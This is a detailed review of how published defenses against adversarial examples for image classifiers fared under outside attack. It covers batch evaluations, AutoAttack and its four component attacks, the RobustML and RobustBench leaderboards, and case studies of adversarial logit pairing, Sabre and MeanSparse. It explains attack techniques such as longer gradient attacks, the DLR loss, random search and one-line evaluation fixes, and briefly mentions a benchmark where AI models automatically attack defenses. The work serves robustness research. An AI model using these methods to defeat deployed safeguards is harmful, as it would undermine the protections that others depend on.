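- Eight defenses ended below 5% accuracy, or with practically every attack succeeding. They include k-winners-take-all, Pang's training loss and an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, which fell from a reported 57% to under 5%.
- Two had to be scored by the size of change an attacker needs. The Fourier defense raised no barrier at all: changing a median of 14.8 pixels was enough, against 15 for an undefended network. A detector for speech recognition, the only defense in the batch that was not for images, raised the median change from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.
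- Three kept accuracy above 10%. Mixup inference, which blends each input with other pictures, fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the network it was built on. ME-Net kept 15% in its plain form and 32% with adversarial training. The two versions of asymmetrical adversarial training fell from 30% to 11% and from 55% to 37%.

Some of the surviving accuracy came from ordinary adversarial training. ME-Net's architecture reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone, so the added component had lowered its robustness. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that if the attack used during training is weak against the new component, the network never learns to resist a strong one.

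Some of the breaks took little effort. In the case of an ensemble trained to keep its member networks diverse, anyone with the original code could have made the first few changes to the attack in an afternoon. The ensemble's reported accuracy was 48.4% under a small limit of 0.01. Tripling the attack's step size cut this to 26%. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 50 cut it to 20%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. Making three attempts per picture instead of one gave 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture and works back toward the original, gave 5%, and repeating that attack gave 0%.

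The group offered its adversarial examples to the teams behind all thirteen defenses, a check that no other batch test covered here includes. Twelve teams confirmed that the attacks worked, and one did not respond.

### AutoAttack, one fixed test for every model

In the same year, Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack and ran it with the same settings on more than 50 models from 35 papers, instead of designing an attack for each defense. This takes far less effort per model, and nobody can accuse the tester of trying harder on one defense than on another.

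The first two attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size automatically. The step starts at twice the limit ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and the attack runs for 100 steps. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and restarts from the best point found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

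The two versions differ in the loss. The first uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. This loss has a weakness. If a network is extremely confident, the probability is so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its labels but can disable an attack of this kind. The second version therefore uses a ratio of score differences,

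DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the score for the correct label and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Any multiplier cancels out. AutoAttack uses a variant of this formula that aims at one wrong label at a time and tries nine of them.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and succeeds if that change is within the limit. The fourth, Square Attack, is the random search from the previous section. It uses only the network's output scores and tries up to 5,000 changes per picture. AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

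Each of the four attacks fails badly on some model, which is the reason to run them together. On a network by Atzmon and colleagues, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 79.67%, while the ratio attack left it at 41.16%. On k-winners-take-all, FAB did not lower the clean accuracy of 79.28%, while Square Attack cut it to 20.44%.

Forty-nine of the models always produce the same output for the same input. The other six include random elements, and Croce and Hein tested three of those at two limits, which makes nine results for the six. The drops from claimed to measured accuracy were as follows.

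| Drop in percentage points | Models without randomness | Results for randomized models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Up to 5 | 27 | 0 |
| 5 to 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 to 30 | 5 | 5 |
| More than 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 49 | 9 |

The one model that did not drop came out 0.03 points above its claim, and its authors had used a much more expensive attack with 180 restarts. Among the 49, the median drop is 3.9 points. The typical claim was a little too high, and about a quarter of the claims were far too high. (For three of the randomized models, the claimed figures are less exact, because Croce and Hein had to estimate them from the original paper.)

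The number of models AutoAttack "broke" depends almost entirely on the rule used to count them. Of the 49 models, 48 scored below their claims, 21 scored below half of their clean accuracy, 13 dropped by more than 10 points, and five fell below 1%, with a sixth at 1.02%. The largest drop was on MNIST, where a network by Taghanaki and colleagues went from a claimed 64.25% to zero. With the randomized models included, 12 of the 35 papers have at least one model that dropped by more than 10 points.

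These proportions are much lower than thirteen out of thirteen, partly because of which models were chosen. Many of the 35 papers propose variations on adversarial training, the one approach that had survived earlier tests, whereas Tramèr and colleagues looked for a variety of defenses. The sample also depended on availability, since Croce and Hein used public models where they could, asked authors for others and retrained a few, but several authors did not reply or could not supply a model. If authors with weak defenses were less willing to share them, the true drops are larger. Two of the papers were rejected ICLR submissions, so the sample isn't limited to work that passed review.

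The other reason is that a fixed test misses some weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues note that the two studies share four defenses, and that AutoAttack only partly succeeded on two of these, which their own attacks broke completely. AutoAttack left k-winners-take-all with 18.50% accuracy. Croce and Hein themselves got this down to 8.0% on a sample of 500 pictures by giving Square Attack twice as many tries and ten restarts. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to detectors, which make up a good part of the hand-picked batches.

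However, hand-built attacks are not always stronger. On ME-Net, the adaptive attack left 15% accuracy for the plain version and 32% for the adversarially trained one, while AutoAttack left 18.2% and 26.3%. If the two teams tested the same trained networks, the best known value comes from the adaptive attack for the plain version and from AutoAttack for the adversarially trained one, and the adaptive attack's 32% was several points too high.

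### Two narrower batches

Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine recent defenses against attackers who cannot see inside the network. Such attackers train a substitute network, craft adversarial examples against it, and hope the same examples fool the target. Seven of the nine defenses improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network. One of the nine, Buffer Zones, was the team's own. Because these attackers are weaker than white-box attackers, a good result against them is little evidence of white-box robustness, though a poor result is strong evidence against a defense that claims it.

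The 2022 study by Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested nine defenses that adapt to each input at test time. None significantly improved on static defenses, which use networks that stay fixed after training, and some weakened the network they were supposed to protect.

The table puts the six batches together. The results are not on a common scale, because each team had its own idea of failure.

| Batch | How the testers chose | Number tested | What counts as failure here | Result |
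|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Recent detection methods | 10 detectors from 7 papers | Attacks get past the detector | 10 failed |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Uncertified white-box defenses at one conference | 9 defenses | Accuracy clearly below the claim | 6 failed fully, 1 partly, 2 held |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Distinct ideas from three conferences | 13 defenses | Accuracy clearly below the claim | 13 failed, 3 of them with more than 10% accuracy left |
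| Croce and Hein, 2020 | Recent models they could obtain | 49 models without randomness, 6 with | Drop of more than 10 points | 13 of 49 failed, and 7 of 9 randomized results |
| Mahmood and colleagues, 2020 | Recent defenses, one their own | 9 defenses | Gain of less than 25% under black-box attack | 7 failed |
| Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022 | Recent defenses that adapt at test time | 9 defenses | No significant gain over static defenses | 9 failed |

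The three batches with near-total failure consist of detectors, hand-picked novel ideas and test-time methods, and include little plain adversarial training. Where adversarial training makes up much of the sample, as with AutoAttack, most models lose only a few points. Even in the ICLR batch, the two defenses that held were forms of adversarial training.

### Running totals and what they count twice

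People often quote the number of defenses that one person has broken. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) says he has broken over 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones. He does not list them, and nobody else can check the unpublished ones.

Most of the published total of "over 30" broken defenses is probably already in the table. Carlini co-wrote the 2017, 2018 and 2020 studies that broke ten detectors, seven ICLR defenses and thirteen others. That makes 30, or 27 if counted by paper. The rest would come from papers on one or two defenses at a time, such as his attacks with Wagner on defensive distillation and on MagNet, or the attack on feature squeezing that he wrote with He, Wei and others. Citing the total as further evidence alongside the three studies therefore counts nearly all of it twice.

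A running total also leaves out how many defenses were attacked. Carlini does not say how many he failed to break, although the 2018 study records at least two. A personal total also grows fastest when the defenses are easy to break. The defense that prompted his 2024 post was claimed to keep over 60% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who may change every pixel by half its range. Such an attacker can turn every digit gray, which limits any classifier to 10% accuracy. Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code and accuracy fell to 0%. The authors then issued two revised versions, and another one-line change broke each of them, so the total could rise by one or by three.

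The same post discusses a defense from the previous year's conference with a reported attack success rate of only about 30% when each pixel could change by 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by 1 can already replace the picture with any other, so the claim is false, and a reader can refute it without running an attack. A list that records only successful attacks would have no entry for this refutation.

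The six batches overlap less with each other. They contain 7, 9, 13, 35, 9 and 9 papers, or 82 in all. Mądry's paper is in both the ICLR batch and the AutoAttack batch. The AutoAttack batch shares four papers with the hand-picked thirteen: k-winners-take-all, ME-Net, and Pang's training loss and diverse ensemble. Four of the nine defenses in the black-box study are also among the thirteen, including k-winners-take-all and the diverse ensemble, which appear in three batches. The 2017 detectors and the 2022 test-time defenses appear in no other batch. Removing the nine repeats leaves about 73 different papers.

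The six studies share authors more than they share defenses. Carlini is an author of three, and Croce and Hein are authors of two others. In 2024 Carlini estimated that hundreds or even thousands of researchers could break defenses like these, and wondered why dozens of them weren't racing to do it. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next defense published at a top security conference before he did.

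## Lists of broken defenses and notices on the original papers

An attack paper names the defenses it breaks, but the papers that proposed those defenses came earlier and can't mention the attack. A reader who starts from a defense paper will learn that the defense was broken only if someone has since recorded the attack on a public list or in a notice on that paper.

### A list kept by volunteers

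RobustML is a community list that opened in 2018. It accepts white-box defenses and outside tests of them, as long as the code is public. Each row gives the paper, dataset, threat model, clean accuracy, authors' claim and any outside analyses. Anyone can submit a defense or an analysis. Defenses that exist only as preprints go on a second list with the same columns except the conference.

The project also offers a small software package, RobustML, meant to make it easy to state specific, testable claims. A defender writes a short piece of code that specifies the dataset and the threat model (for example, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03) and returns a label for any picture. The code can also give an attacker access to the network's scores, which a white-box attack needs. An attacker writes matching code, and a standard function runs the attack against the defense. A tester who takes the limit from the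 defender's code won't accidentally use 8/255 on a model with a claimed limit of 0.03, as happened with Kumari's defense.

The main list has 17 rows from 14 papers, and the RobustML list of preprints has five rows from four papers. The most recent conference on the main list is NeurIPS 2019. The preprint list still includes Mustafa's paper, although a major computer-vision conference published it in 2019.

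The claims are hard to compare because the papers use different measures. Two of the ImageNet papers count only pictures that the underlying network labels correctly before any attack. One of these, pixel deflection, claims 81%, which would be about 61% of all pictures if the underlying network labels 75% of them correctly. The row for defensive distillation gives the attacker's success rate (0.45%) instead of an accuracy, for an attack allowed to change 112 of the 784 pixels in a digit. Guo's claim of 70% is for an average change of 0.06, whereas most other rows set a maximum for every picture. An attacker held to an average can change difficult pictures more and easy ones less.

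The table compares the 18 papers with published attacks, whether or not anyone submitted those attacks to the list. Three of the defenses in it have not appeared earlier in this report. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, pixel deflection swaps randomly chosen pixels for nearby ones, and the guided denoiser is a network trained to remove the attacker's change.

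| What later happened to the claim | Published papers | Preprints |
|---|---|---|
| An outside attack refuted it by a wide margin | 8 (defensive distillation, pixel deflection, guided denoiser, random resizing and padding, thermometer encoding, Guo's input transformations, stochastic activation pruning, PixelDefend) | 2 (adversarial logit pairing, Mustafa) |
| Outside attacks lowered it by a few points | 2 (Mądry, Kumari) | 0 |
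| It rests at least partly on a certificate | 3 | 0 |
| None of the six batch tests covered it | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 4 |

At least 12 of the 18 papers have therefore had an outside check, and ten of those lost most of what they claimed. The result for adversarial logit pairing has a complication, described below. Most of the ten are not new evidence, since five belong to the ICLR 2018 batch and Mustafa's defense was in the AutoAttack batch. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) cites, among other earlier refutations, two papers that attack three more of the ten. One is on defensive distillation and the other is on the white-box defenses at CVPR 2018, a computer-vision conference.

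For papers with certificates, the list can show the most that future attacks could lower a claimed accuracy, if the proofs are correct. This limit is the gap between the accuracy under attack and the certified accuracy. In one paper's three rows, the gap is 0.05 percentage points for handwritten digits, 4.1 for pictures of clothing and 1.1 for traffic signs.

### Why the list stopped growing

Croce and colleagues, who built RobustBench, call RobustML a valuable contribution but say it no longer gives a full picture of the field. They explain that it runs no attacks of its own and relies entirely on submitted evaluations, which "do not occur often enough".

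Incentives probably explain much of this. Someone who breaks a defense can publish a paper about it but gets little further credit for adding the result to a list, and those who try and fail may have nothing to publish. An empty cell in the analyses column can therefore mean that nobody tried to break the defense, that someone tried and failed, or that someone succeeded but didn't report it to the list. A standard test avoids this problem because the people who run it score every model they accept.

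But a standard test can cover only models on which it works. RobustBench excludes networks that have zero gradients, use random elements or solve an optimization problem for each input, because such defenses often defeat the standard attacks without being robust. At least six of the 14 published papers on the RobustML list would be ineligible. Thermometer encoding, Guo's rounding and the decision trees in one of the certified papers remove the gradient, while random resizing, stochastic activation pruning and pixel deflection use random choices. By the end of 2018, attacks built for them had broken five of these six defenses, all but the decision trees.

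A volunteer list can also record each claim under its own threat model, while a leaderboard has to choose one limit for all defenses. The list could have become the better record of unusual defenses if enough people had maintained it. It is a good record of a small group of defenses from 2016 to 2019, but the absence of a later defense is no evidence of whether that defense has been broken.

### Adversarial logit pairing

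Adversarial logit pairing is on the preprint list with a claim of 27.9%. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, set out to make adversarial training work on ImageNet, where earlier defenses had kept almost no accuracy under strong white-box attacks. Logits are the raw scores that a network gives to each label. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give a picture and its adversarial version the same label. The new method also pushes their scores together, by adding a term to the training loss:

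λ · (1/m) · Σ D(f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ)).

Here f gives the logits, x̃ᵢ is the adversarial version of picture xᵢ, m is the number of pictures in the batch, D measures the distance between two sets of logits, and λ is the term's weight.

With a limit of 16/255, the accuracy under attack was 27.9%. The same team's adversarial training without the extra term reached 3.9%, and the best earlier method reached 1.5%. These figures are for targeted attacks, which try to produce one particular wrong label. Kannan's team chose them because ImageNet has many near-identical classes, and confusing two similar dog breeds is a minor error. Their attacks took at most ten steps. Training took about six days on 53 machines with one graphics processor each.

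Four months later, Engstrom and colleagues ran the defense authors' evaluation code on the network those authors had released. Raising the number of attack steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered the accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own version of the attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the label the attacker wanted in 98.6% of cases. When the attacker accepted any wrong label, accuracy was 0.1%.

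Plots of the loss around individual pictures suggest why the first evaluation went wrong. Training with logit pairing sometimes made the loss bumpier close to a picture, so an attack that follows the gradient needed more steps to succeed. With more steps, the attack succeeded about as often as on an undefended network, and both networks had roughly 0% accuracy at a perturbation size of 16/255.

Engstrom's group also objected to how the network had been trained. The inner attack in Mądry's method searches for the most damaging change, while the one in Kannan's version searches for a change that produces a chosen label. A network can learn to resist being pushed toward randomly chosen labels and still be easy to push toward some other one, so a defense that resists only targeted attacks is weaker than one that resists all attacks. Athalye's 2018 study advised using targeted attacks on ImageNet,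 but that advice was meant for judging attacks, not for training networks.

Kannan's team acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but replied that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. The two papers do describe different networks. Kannan's team used InceptionV3 for ImageNet, and Engstrom's group attacked a residual network. So Engstrom's 0.6% does not strictly refute Kannan's 27.9%, because nobody outside Kannan's team could test the model that produced it. It does show that the released network had almost no robustness. In later tests, the method did seem to add some robustness, especially in combination with adversarial training, but much less than the original paper claimed.

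None of this appears in the March 2018 version of the paper, whose abstract calls the method the state of the art on ImageNet. The authors' reply, which readers need in order to weigh the two figures, appears in the attackers' paper. That paper's comparison table wrongly gives 1.5% as the accuracy of Mądry's method on ImageNet. In the original paper, that figure belongs to an older kind of adversarial training, and the version based on Mądry's method scored 3.9%. Lists copied from attack papers will repeat mistakes like this.

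The logit pairing paper also reports an attack on an older defense, ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made for several other networks. That defense had a reported accuracy of 66.6% against attackers without access to the network. Kannan and colleagues reduced this to 47.1% using adversarial examples made on their own network. The later failure of logit pairing doesn't undo that result, because the examples still fool the older network. But someone looking for attacks on ensemble adversarial training might not think to search a paper that proposes a different defense.

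### Sabre

Sabre, the defense from the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy that prompted Carlini's post, alters each input before classification. Besides the impossible figure at a limit of half the pixel range, its paper reported 83% accuracy on unmodified inputs and 94% under attack. The authors replied to Carlini that accuracy rose under attack because the defense removes noise. He pointed out that an attacker would then do better by leaving the inputs unchanged, which would keep accuracy at 83%. Anyone could therefore have worked out from the published numbers that the attack used in the evaluation must have been extremely weak.

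The cause was one line of Sabre's evaluation code, which took a workaround that Athalye's group had used against rounding and wrongly applied it to Sabre's own input transformation. When Carlini removed the workaround from that line, accuracy dropped to 0%.

The authors answered that the code they had released was incomplete, and published a new version with a component that the paper did not describe. The new code included a rounding step, and the workaround was now missing from the one place that needed it. Carlini added the workaround there, again by changing one line, and the attack worked again.

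The authors argued that they had left the new component out of the paper because space was limited and the component was not fundamental to the method. Carlini replied that this can't be right if the component makes the defense secure. Either the defense fails without it, in which case the paper should have described it, or the defense was never secure.

They then told Carlini that the repair needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. He emailed them six times in six weeks asking for code or a description, and appealed to the conference's program chairs, who could not get him the information either. He published his account on May 6, 2024, two weeks before the conference. The code arrived about three weeks later, with changes to some 300 lines that the paper also did not describe, and Carlini broke the defense by disabling one line.

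By then Sabre's code had three versions, and the paper fully described neither of the two revisions. Anyone who downloads the latest code gets a different defense from the one the reviewers accepted. Carlini's post records what happened to each version but never names the defense, so a search for "Sabre" could easily miss it. His separate attack paper, *Cutting through Buggy Adversarial Example Defenses*, does name it.

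### Where a correction can appear

In both cases, the information about the break came from the attackers. A notice could reach readers of the defense paper in several places, but someone has to choose to put it there.

Most papers in this field first appear on arXiv, a public preprint server. Only a paper's authors can revise or withdraw it, and readers cannot comment on the site. Authors who accept that their defense is broken can post a new version with the lower figure, or withdraw the paper with a short explanation. Earlier versions stay available either way, and people who saved or cited one get no notice of the change. Authors also withdraw papers for many other reasons and explain them in their own words, so counting withdrawals would not give a count of broken defenses.

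ICLR handles its submissions on OpenReview, a website that shows the reviews and the authors' replies beside each paper and usually allows public comments for at least part of the process. An attacker can use these comments to reach readers without the authors' permission. But a comment does not change the paper, and someone who finds the file through a search engine may never see the OpenReview page. A conference that keeps its reviews private has no such page. In Sabre's case, the program chairs were the only people left to ask.

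A formal erratum would be more visible, because the publisher attaches it to the official record. Errata suit some failures better than others. Sabre's evaluation contained a programming mistake and its paper reported impossible numbers, which are the kind of errors errata exist to correct. Another defense from the previous year's conference was supposed to withstand an attacker who can overwrite the central 90% of an image of a digit. Nearly all of the digit lies within that area, so an editor could reject the claim without running any code.

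Mądry's 45.8% is different because a 20-step attack still leaves that much accuracy, so the original measurement was not wrong. A publisher that required an erratum every time someone improved on an attack would have to correct nearly every uncertified defense paper, most by a few points. It would be more practical to require one when an evaluation had a bug, or when a stronger attack within the stated limit removes most of the reported accuracy. Adversarial logit pairing would be a hard case even then, because its authors maintained that their figure came from other models. The publisher might appropriately have noted only that the released network did not reproduce the result.

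Code repositories preserve the most detail. Engstrom's group published their evaluation code, so anyone can rerun the attack on the released network instead of relying on either side's claims. But the defense's code and the attack's code are in separate repositories with different owners, and someone who finds the defense may have no reason to look for the attack. Repositories also change, so a result on Sabre's first version is useful only to someone who knows which version it refers to.

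Some defenses are now used mainly for teaching. Carlini and colleagues added 24 implementations from a Google self-study course to the real-world defenses in their benchmark. These are published defenses, rewritten to be as simple as possible so that students can practice breaking them. Students who complete the course will know why those methods fail, but the exercises don't help someone who has just come across one of the original papers.

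Other records are too condensed for a reader to check whether a particular defense has failed. In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues say that later analysis has shown over thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective, but they don't say which ones. They cite five papers, three of which are the batch tests of ten detectors, thirteen defenses and nine test-time methods, 32 in total. The five don't include the ICLR 2018 batch, which broke seven more.

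The same project has a public table, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, that works more like a registry. It lists the defenses in the benchmark and the results of attacks on each by several AI models. Visitors can filter the list by whether an attack succeeded and open a log with the defense's clean accuracy, its accuracy under attack and a record of what the AI model did.

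Unlike RobustML, this table records failed attacks as well as successful ones. It also needs no volunteers, because a program can attempt every defense on the list. But it covers only the defenses in one benchmark, which judges success by its own half-clean rule at its own limit, not by the claims in each defense's paper. A mark of "not successfully attacked" means only that the listed AI models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, failed. These models are far weaker than those available in late 2026, and people may have broken the same defense years earlier.

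## Leaderboard flags and downgraded entries

RobustML depended on volunteers to test the defenses it listed. RobustBench instead runs the same test, AutoAttack, on every model it accepts. Its public table has one column that flags entries whose AutoAttack result may be too high, and another that gives the "best known" robust accuracy, which drops below the AutoAttack figure when someone reports a stronger attack. Both columns concern errors in AutoAttack's results, not in a paper's claims, so counting flags or downgrades would miss some broken defenses. If a paper claimed 60% robust accuracy and AutoAttack correctly measured 0%, the entry would need neither a flag nor a downgrade.

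### Getting onto the leaderboard

RobustBench accepts only classifiers with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimization loop at inference, meaning a search that the defense runs on each picture before labeling it. Croce and colleagues give reasons for each rule:

- Usable gradients: if the gradient is zero, as it is with rounded pixels, a tester needs either an attack that uses no gradients, which is usually weaker, or a workaround built for that defense, which is hard to standardize. The maintainers also knew of no defense that relied on zero gradients alone and had competitive robustness.
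- No randomness: averaging over the random choices often works, but not always. The label of a picture can also change from one run to the next, so robust accuracy no longer means quite the same thing.
- No optimization loop: computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or extremely expensive, and attacks on such defenses usually need losses designed by hand. Defense-GAN is an example.

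*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) illustrates the problem with randomness. It describes how to train networks that mask their gradients even though the added component is fully differentiable. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, was partially effective against single networks of this kind, but randomized ensembles of them easily defeated it. By the paper's estimate, these ensembles score near the record under AutoAttack on three datasets.

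A new entry also needs a public paper, which can be a preprint, and a copy of the trained model, which the maintainers can keep private. If a model's authors have run AutoAttack themselves, the maintainers may list the model temporarily without a copy, but they mark the result as unverified and may later remove it.

The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on all other entries, using CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Testing one medium-sized network took 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor. Over four runs with different random seeds, its accuracy averaged 62.82% with a standard deviation of 0.016 points, or less than two images. The random seed therefore has almost no effect on the result, though a different attack might lower the accuracy further.

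The best known figure is the lowest accuracy from AutoAttack or any other evaluation the maintainers have accepted, and it determines an entry's rank. Croce and colleagues ask for evaluations that give a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, which anyone can submit through the "New external evaluation(s)" form in the project's public code repository. The table doesn't record attacks that fail to lower the accuracy. Matching figures in the two accuracy columns could therefore mean that other attacks failed or that nobody tried any, and an empty cell in RobustML is ambiguous in the same way.

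The table also omits results from some stronger attacks. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) introduced an attack that chooses its starting directions adaptively and discards some pictures as it runs. The paper reports that this attack gave lower robust accuracy than existing attacks in all cases, with about a tenth of the iterations. On a defense called self-adaptive training, adding the two techniques to an ordinary gradient attack gave 53.23%, while RobustBench's best known figure is 53.34%. If both tests used the same network and limit, the listed figure is 0.11 points too high. The maintainers had said they would replace AutoAttack if another standardized attack consistently beat it with similar computation, but as of April 2026 AutoAttack is still the standard.

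### How the flag works

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in order, and each one tries only the pictures on which the earlier ones failed. The flag makes use of that order:

1. The three attacks that use gradients run first. Call the share of pictures still labeled correctly w.
2. Square Attack then tries the remaining pictures. As *Square Attack* (2019) describes, it changes square patches at random positions, and gradient masking does not affect it. Call the share left after this step s.
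3. If w − s is more than 0.2 percentage points, AutoAttack prints a warning and the maintainers flag the entry. On 10,000 pictures, this means that Square Attack succeeded on more than 20 pictures that had survived the gradient attacks.

If a random search finds many adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed, the gradients were probably misleading, as they were with thermometer encoding. The maintainers run additional attacks on each entry they flag and encourage others to do the same.

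Croce and colleagues based the flag on a single case, k-winners-take-all, where Square Attack lowered the accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished. They don't explain why they chose a threshold of 0.2, which is far more sensitive than that case required. They also report no test of the flag on other defenses with known faults, so they give no rate of misses or false alarms. When their paper appeared in 2021, k-winners-take-all was the only flagged entry.

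AutoAttack also automatically checks for models that break the admission rules. These checks date from September 2021, according to a copy of its project page on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

### The CIFAR-10 table in April 2026

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for the ℓ∞ norm lists 98 defended models and one undefended network for comparison. The 98 models come from 67 papers and one software library.

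| Flag column | Models | Best known equals AutoAttack | Lower by less than 1 point | Lower by more than 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Not flagged | 65 | 51 | 12 | 2 |
| Unknown | 31 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 98 | 82 | 12 | 4 |

The two flagged models are k-winners-take-all and the neural ODE model by Kang and colleagues. An earlier copy of the table, which Nicholas Carlini used as a test question for language models in about 2024, has 94 defended models and the same two flags. The four models added since then come from two 2024 papers. No entry is dated after 2024, so this table too has nearly stopped growing.

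All 12 of the small downgrades come from the defense authors' own evaluations and mostly show that those authors were careful. Eleven are from three papers that added an attack called MultiTargeted to AutoAttack, which lowered the results by 0.01 to 0.13 points (0.01 points is one picture). The twelfth is MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with a more accurate one. Adapting AutoAttack to the combination lowered the result by 0.37 points.

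The four large drops are 11.10 points for k-winners-take-all, 7.08 for Kang's model, and 3.14 and 2.18 for two models that use MeanSparse, an operation added to an already trained network. Both flagged models are among the four, but k-winners-take-all can't count as a test of the flag because the maintainers built the flag from that case. This leaves one success and two misses. The maintainers also examine flagged models more closely, so they are more likely to find large drops there. The table doesn't show how many of the 51 unflagged models with matching figures would fail against an attack designed for them.

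All 31 models marked "Unknown" are from 2021 or earlier. The maintainers probably tested them before the flag existed and didn't retest them. None of the 31 has a best known robust accuracy below the one AutoAttack found. AutoAttack alone reduced four of them to 1.35% or less, including the defense by Mustafa and colleagues. Under the half-clean rule, 15 of the 98 models are broken, and only one of those 15 has a flag.

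The table also omits the accuracy each paper originally claimed, although the data file behind each entry has a field for it. The file for *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, which Croce and colleagues print as an example in their instructions, lists a claimed accuracy of 58% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.42%. The public table shows 53.42% in both accuracy columns, so readers can't see that the result is 4.58 points below the claim. The failures most relevant to a count of broken defenses are recorded in the data files, which few readers will open.

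### MeanSparse, downgraded without a flag

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, add a small operation before each activation function of an adversarially trained network. It acts on features, the numbers that the network computes on its way from the picture to the label. If a is a feature's value, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for its channel over the training pictures, the operation outputs

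μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise.

α sets the width of the band around the mean. The idea is that small variations close to the mean carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them. Flattening them should block part of the attack with little loss of clean accuracy.

Inside the band the output is constant, so the gradient through the operation is zero. Amini and colleagues noticed that this would interfere with training, so they added the operation only after training. An attacker who follows the gradient runs into the same problem. But features outside the band pass through unchanged, so the network as a whole still has a partial gradient. This is enough to satisfy RobustBench's first rule, which requires only that gradients be non-zero in general.

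The team searched for the α that gave the highest robustness while preserving clean accuracy. If they measured robustness with ordinary gradient attacks, this search would have favored values that made such attacks fail, whether or not the network became more robust.

The later CIFAR evaluations used the two projected-gradient attacks from AutoAttack, combined with the workaround that Athalye's group had used against rounding. The table gives the results, in percentages, for five of the MeanSparse models on RobustBench. The data come from the leaderboard's CIFAR tables and its maintainers' published model lists.

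| Dataset and norm | Network alone | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ (top-ranked network) | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ (fourth-ranked network) | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 84.97 | 87.28 | 84.33 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 59.56 | 62.12 | 58.92 |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse improved all five networks by 1.0 to 2.6 points. In the later figures, all five MeanSparse models are slightly worse than the networks they were built on, and a sixth, also for ImageNet, shows the same pattern. These deficits are weak evidence that MeanSparse does harm, because most are well under a point and come from comparing different attacks, but they do remove the evidence that it helps. Without the later evaluation, the two CIFAR-10 models would rank first and third on the ℓ∞ table instead of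 second and seventh.

The flag stayed off because Square Attack found almost no adversarial examples that the other attacks had missed. For the model with the top-ranked network, 7,528 images survived AutoAttack. Square Attack can have added at most 20 successes, since more would have triggered the flag. The adapted gradient attack lowered the number of surviving images by another 218 on this model and by 314 on the other.

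One would expect this from mild gradient masking. Against an adversarially trained network, a random search such as Square Attack is usually much weaker than a good gradient attack. If masking lowers the gradient attack's success rate by two or three points, it can still beat the random search easily, and Square Attack will add very little. The flag appears only when masking has weakened the gradient attacks so much that the random search succeeds on images where they failed. A flag is therefore useful evidence of serious masking, but its absence is weak evidence that a figure is right to within a few points, and many recent papers claim improvements of only that size.

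### The CIFAR-100 table

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes instead of ten. In April 2026, RobustBench's table for it had 38 defended models, none flagged and six marked "Unknown". Four of the 38 have a best known robust accuracy below the one AutoAttack found. MeanSparse dropped by 2.53 points and MixedNUTS by 0.11. RobustBench credits the other two drops, of 0.01 and 0.06 points, to MALT, a 2024 attack. These two are the only downgrades in either table whose notes cite a separate paper for the lower figure.

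Every paper in the CIFAR-100 table also has an entry in the CIFAR-10 table, and MeanSparse accounts for the only large drop, so the agreement between the two tables is not independent confirmation. Adding up downgrades across the two would count the same method three times.

### One network and many attacks

Before RobustBench, Mądry's group set up public challenges for MNIST and CIFAR-10 that ranked attacks rather than defenses. For each dataset, the group released one adversarially trained network and invited people to submit attacks against it. Such a leaderboard cannot compare defenses or give a failure rate, but it shows how much accuracy one defense loses when many people attack it.

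Croce and colleagues note that by 2021 the best attack on the CIFAR-10 network was only 0.03 percentage points ahead of the second, which was 0.04 points ahead of the third. When new attacks gain only a few pictures out of 10,000, there may not be much left to find. This is better evidence than a single AutoAttack run, but it is not proof. Croce and colleagues add that researchers had tested new attacks on the same few networks so often that some attacks may have become specialized to them and might do worse on other defenses.

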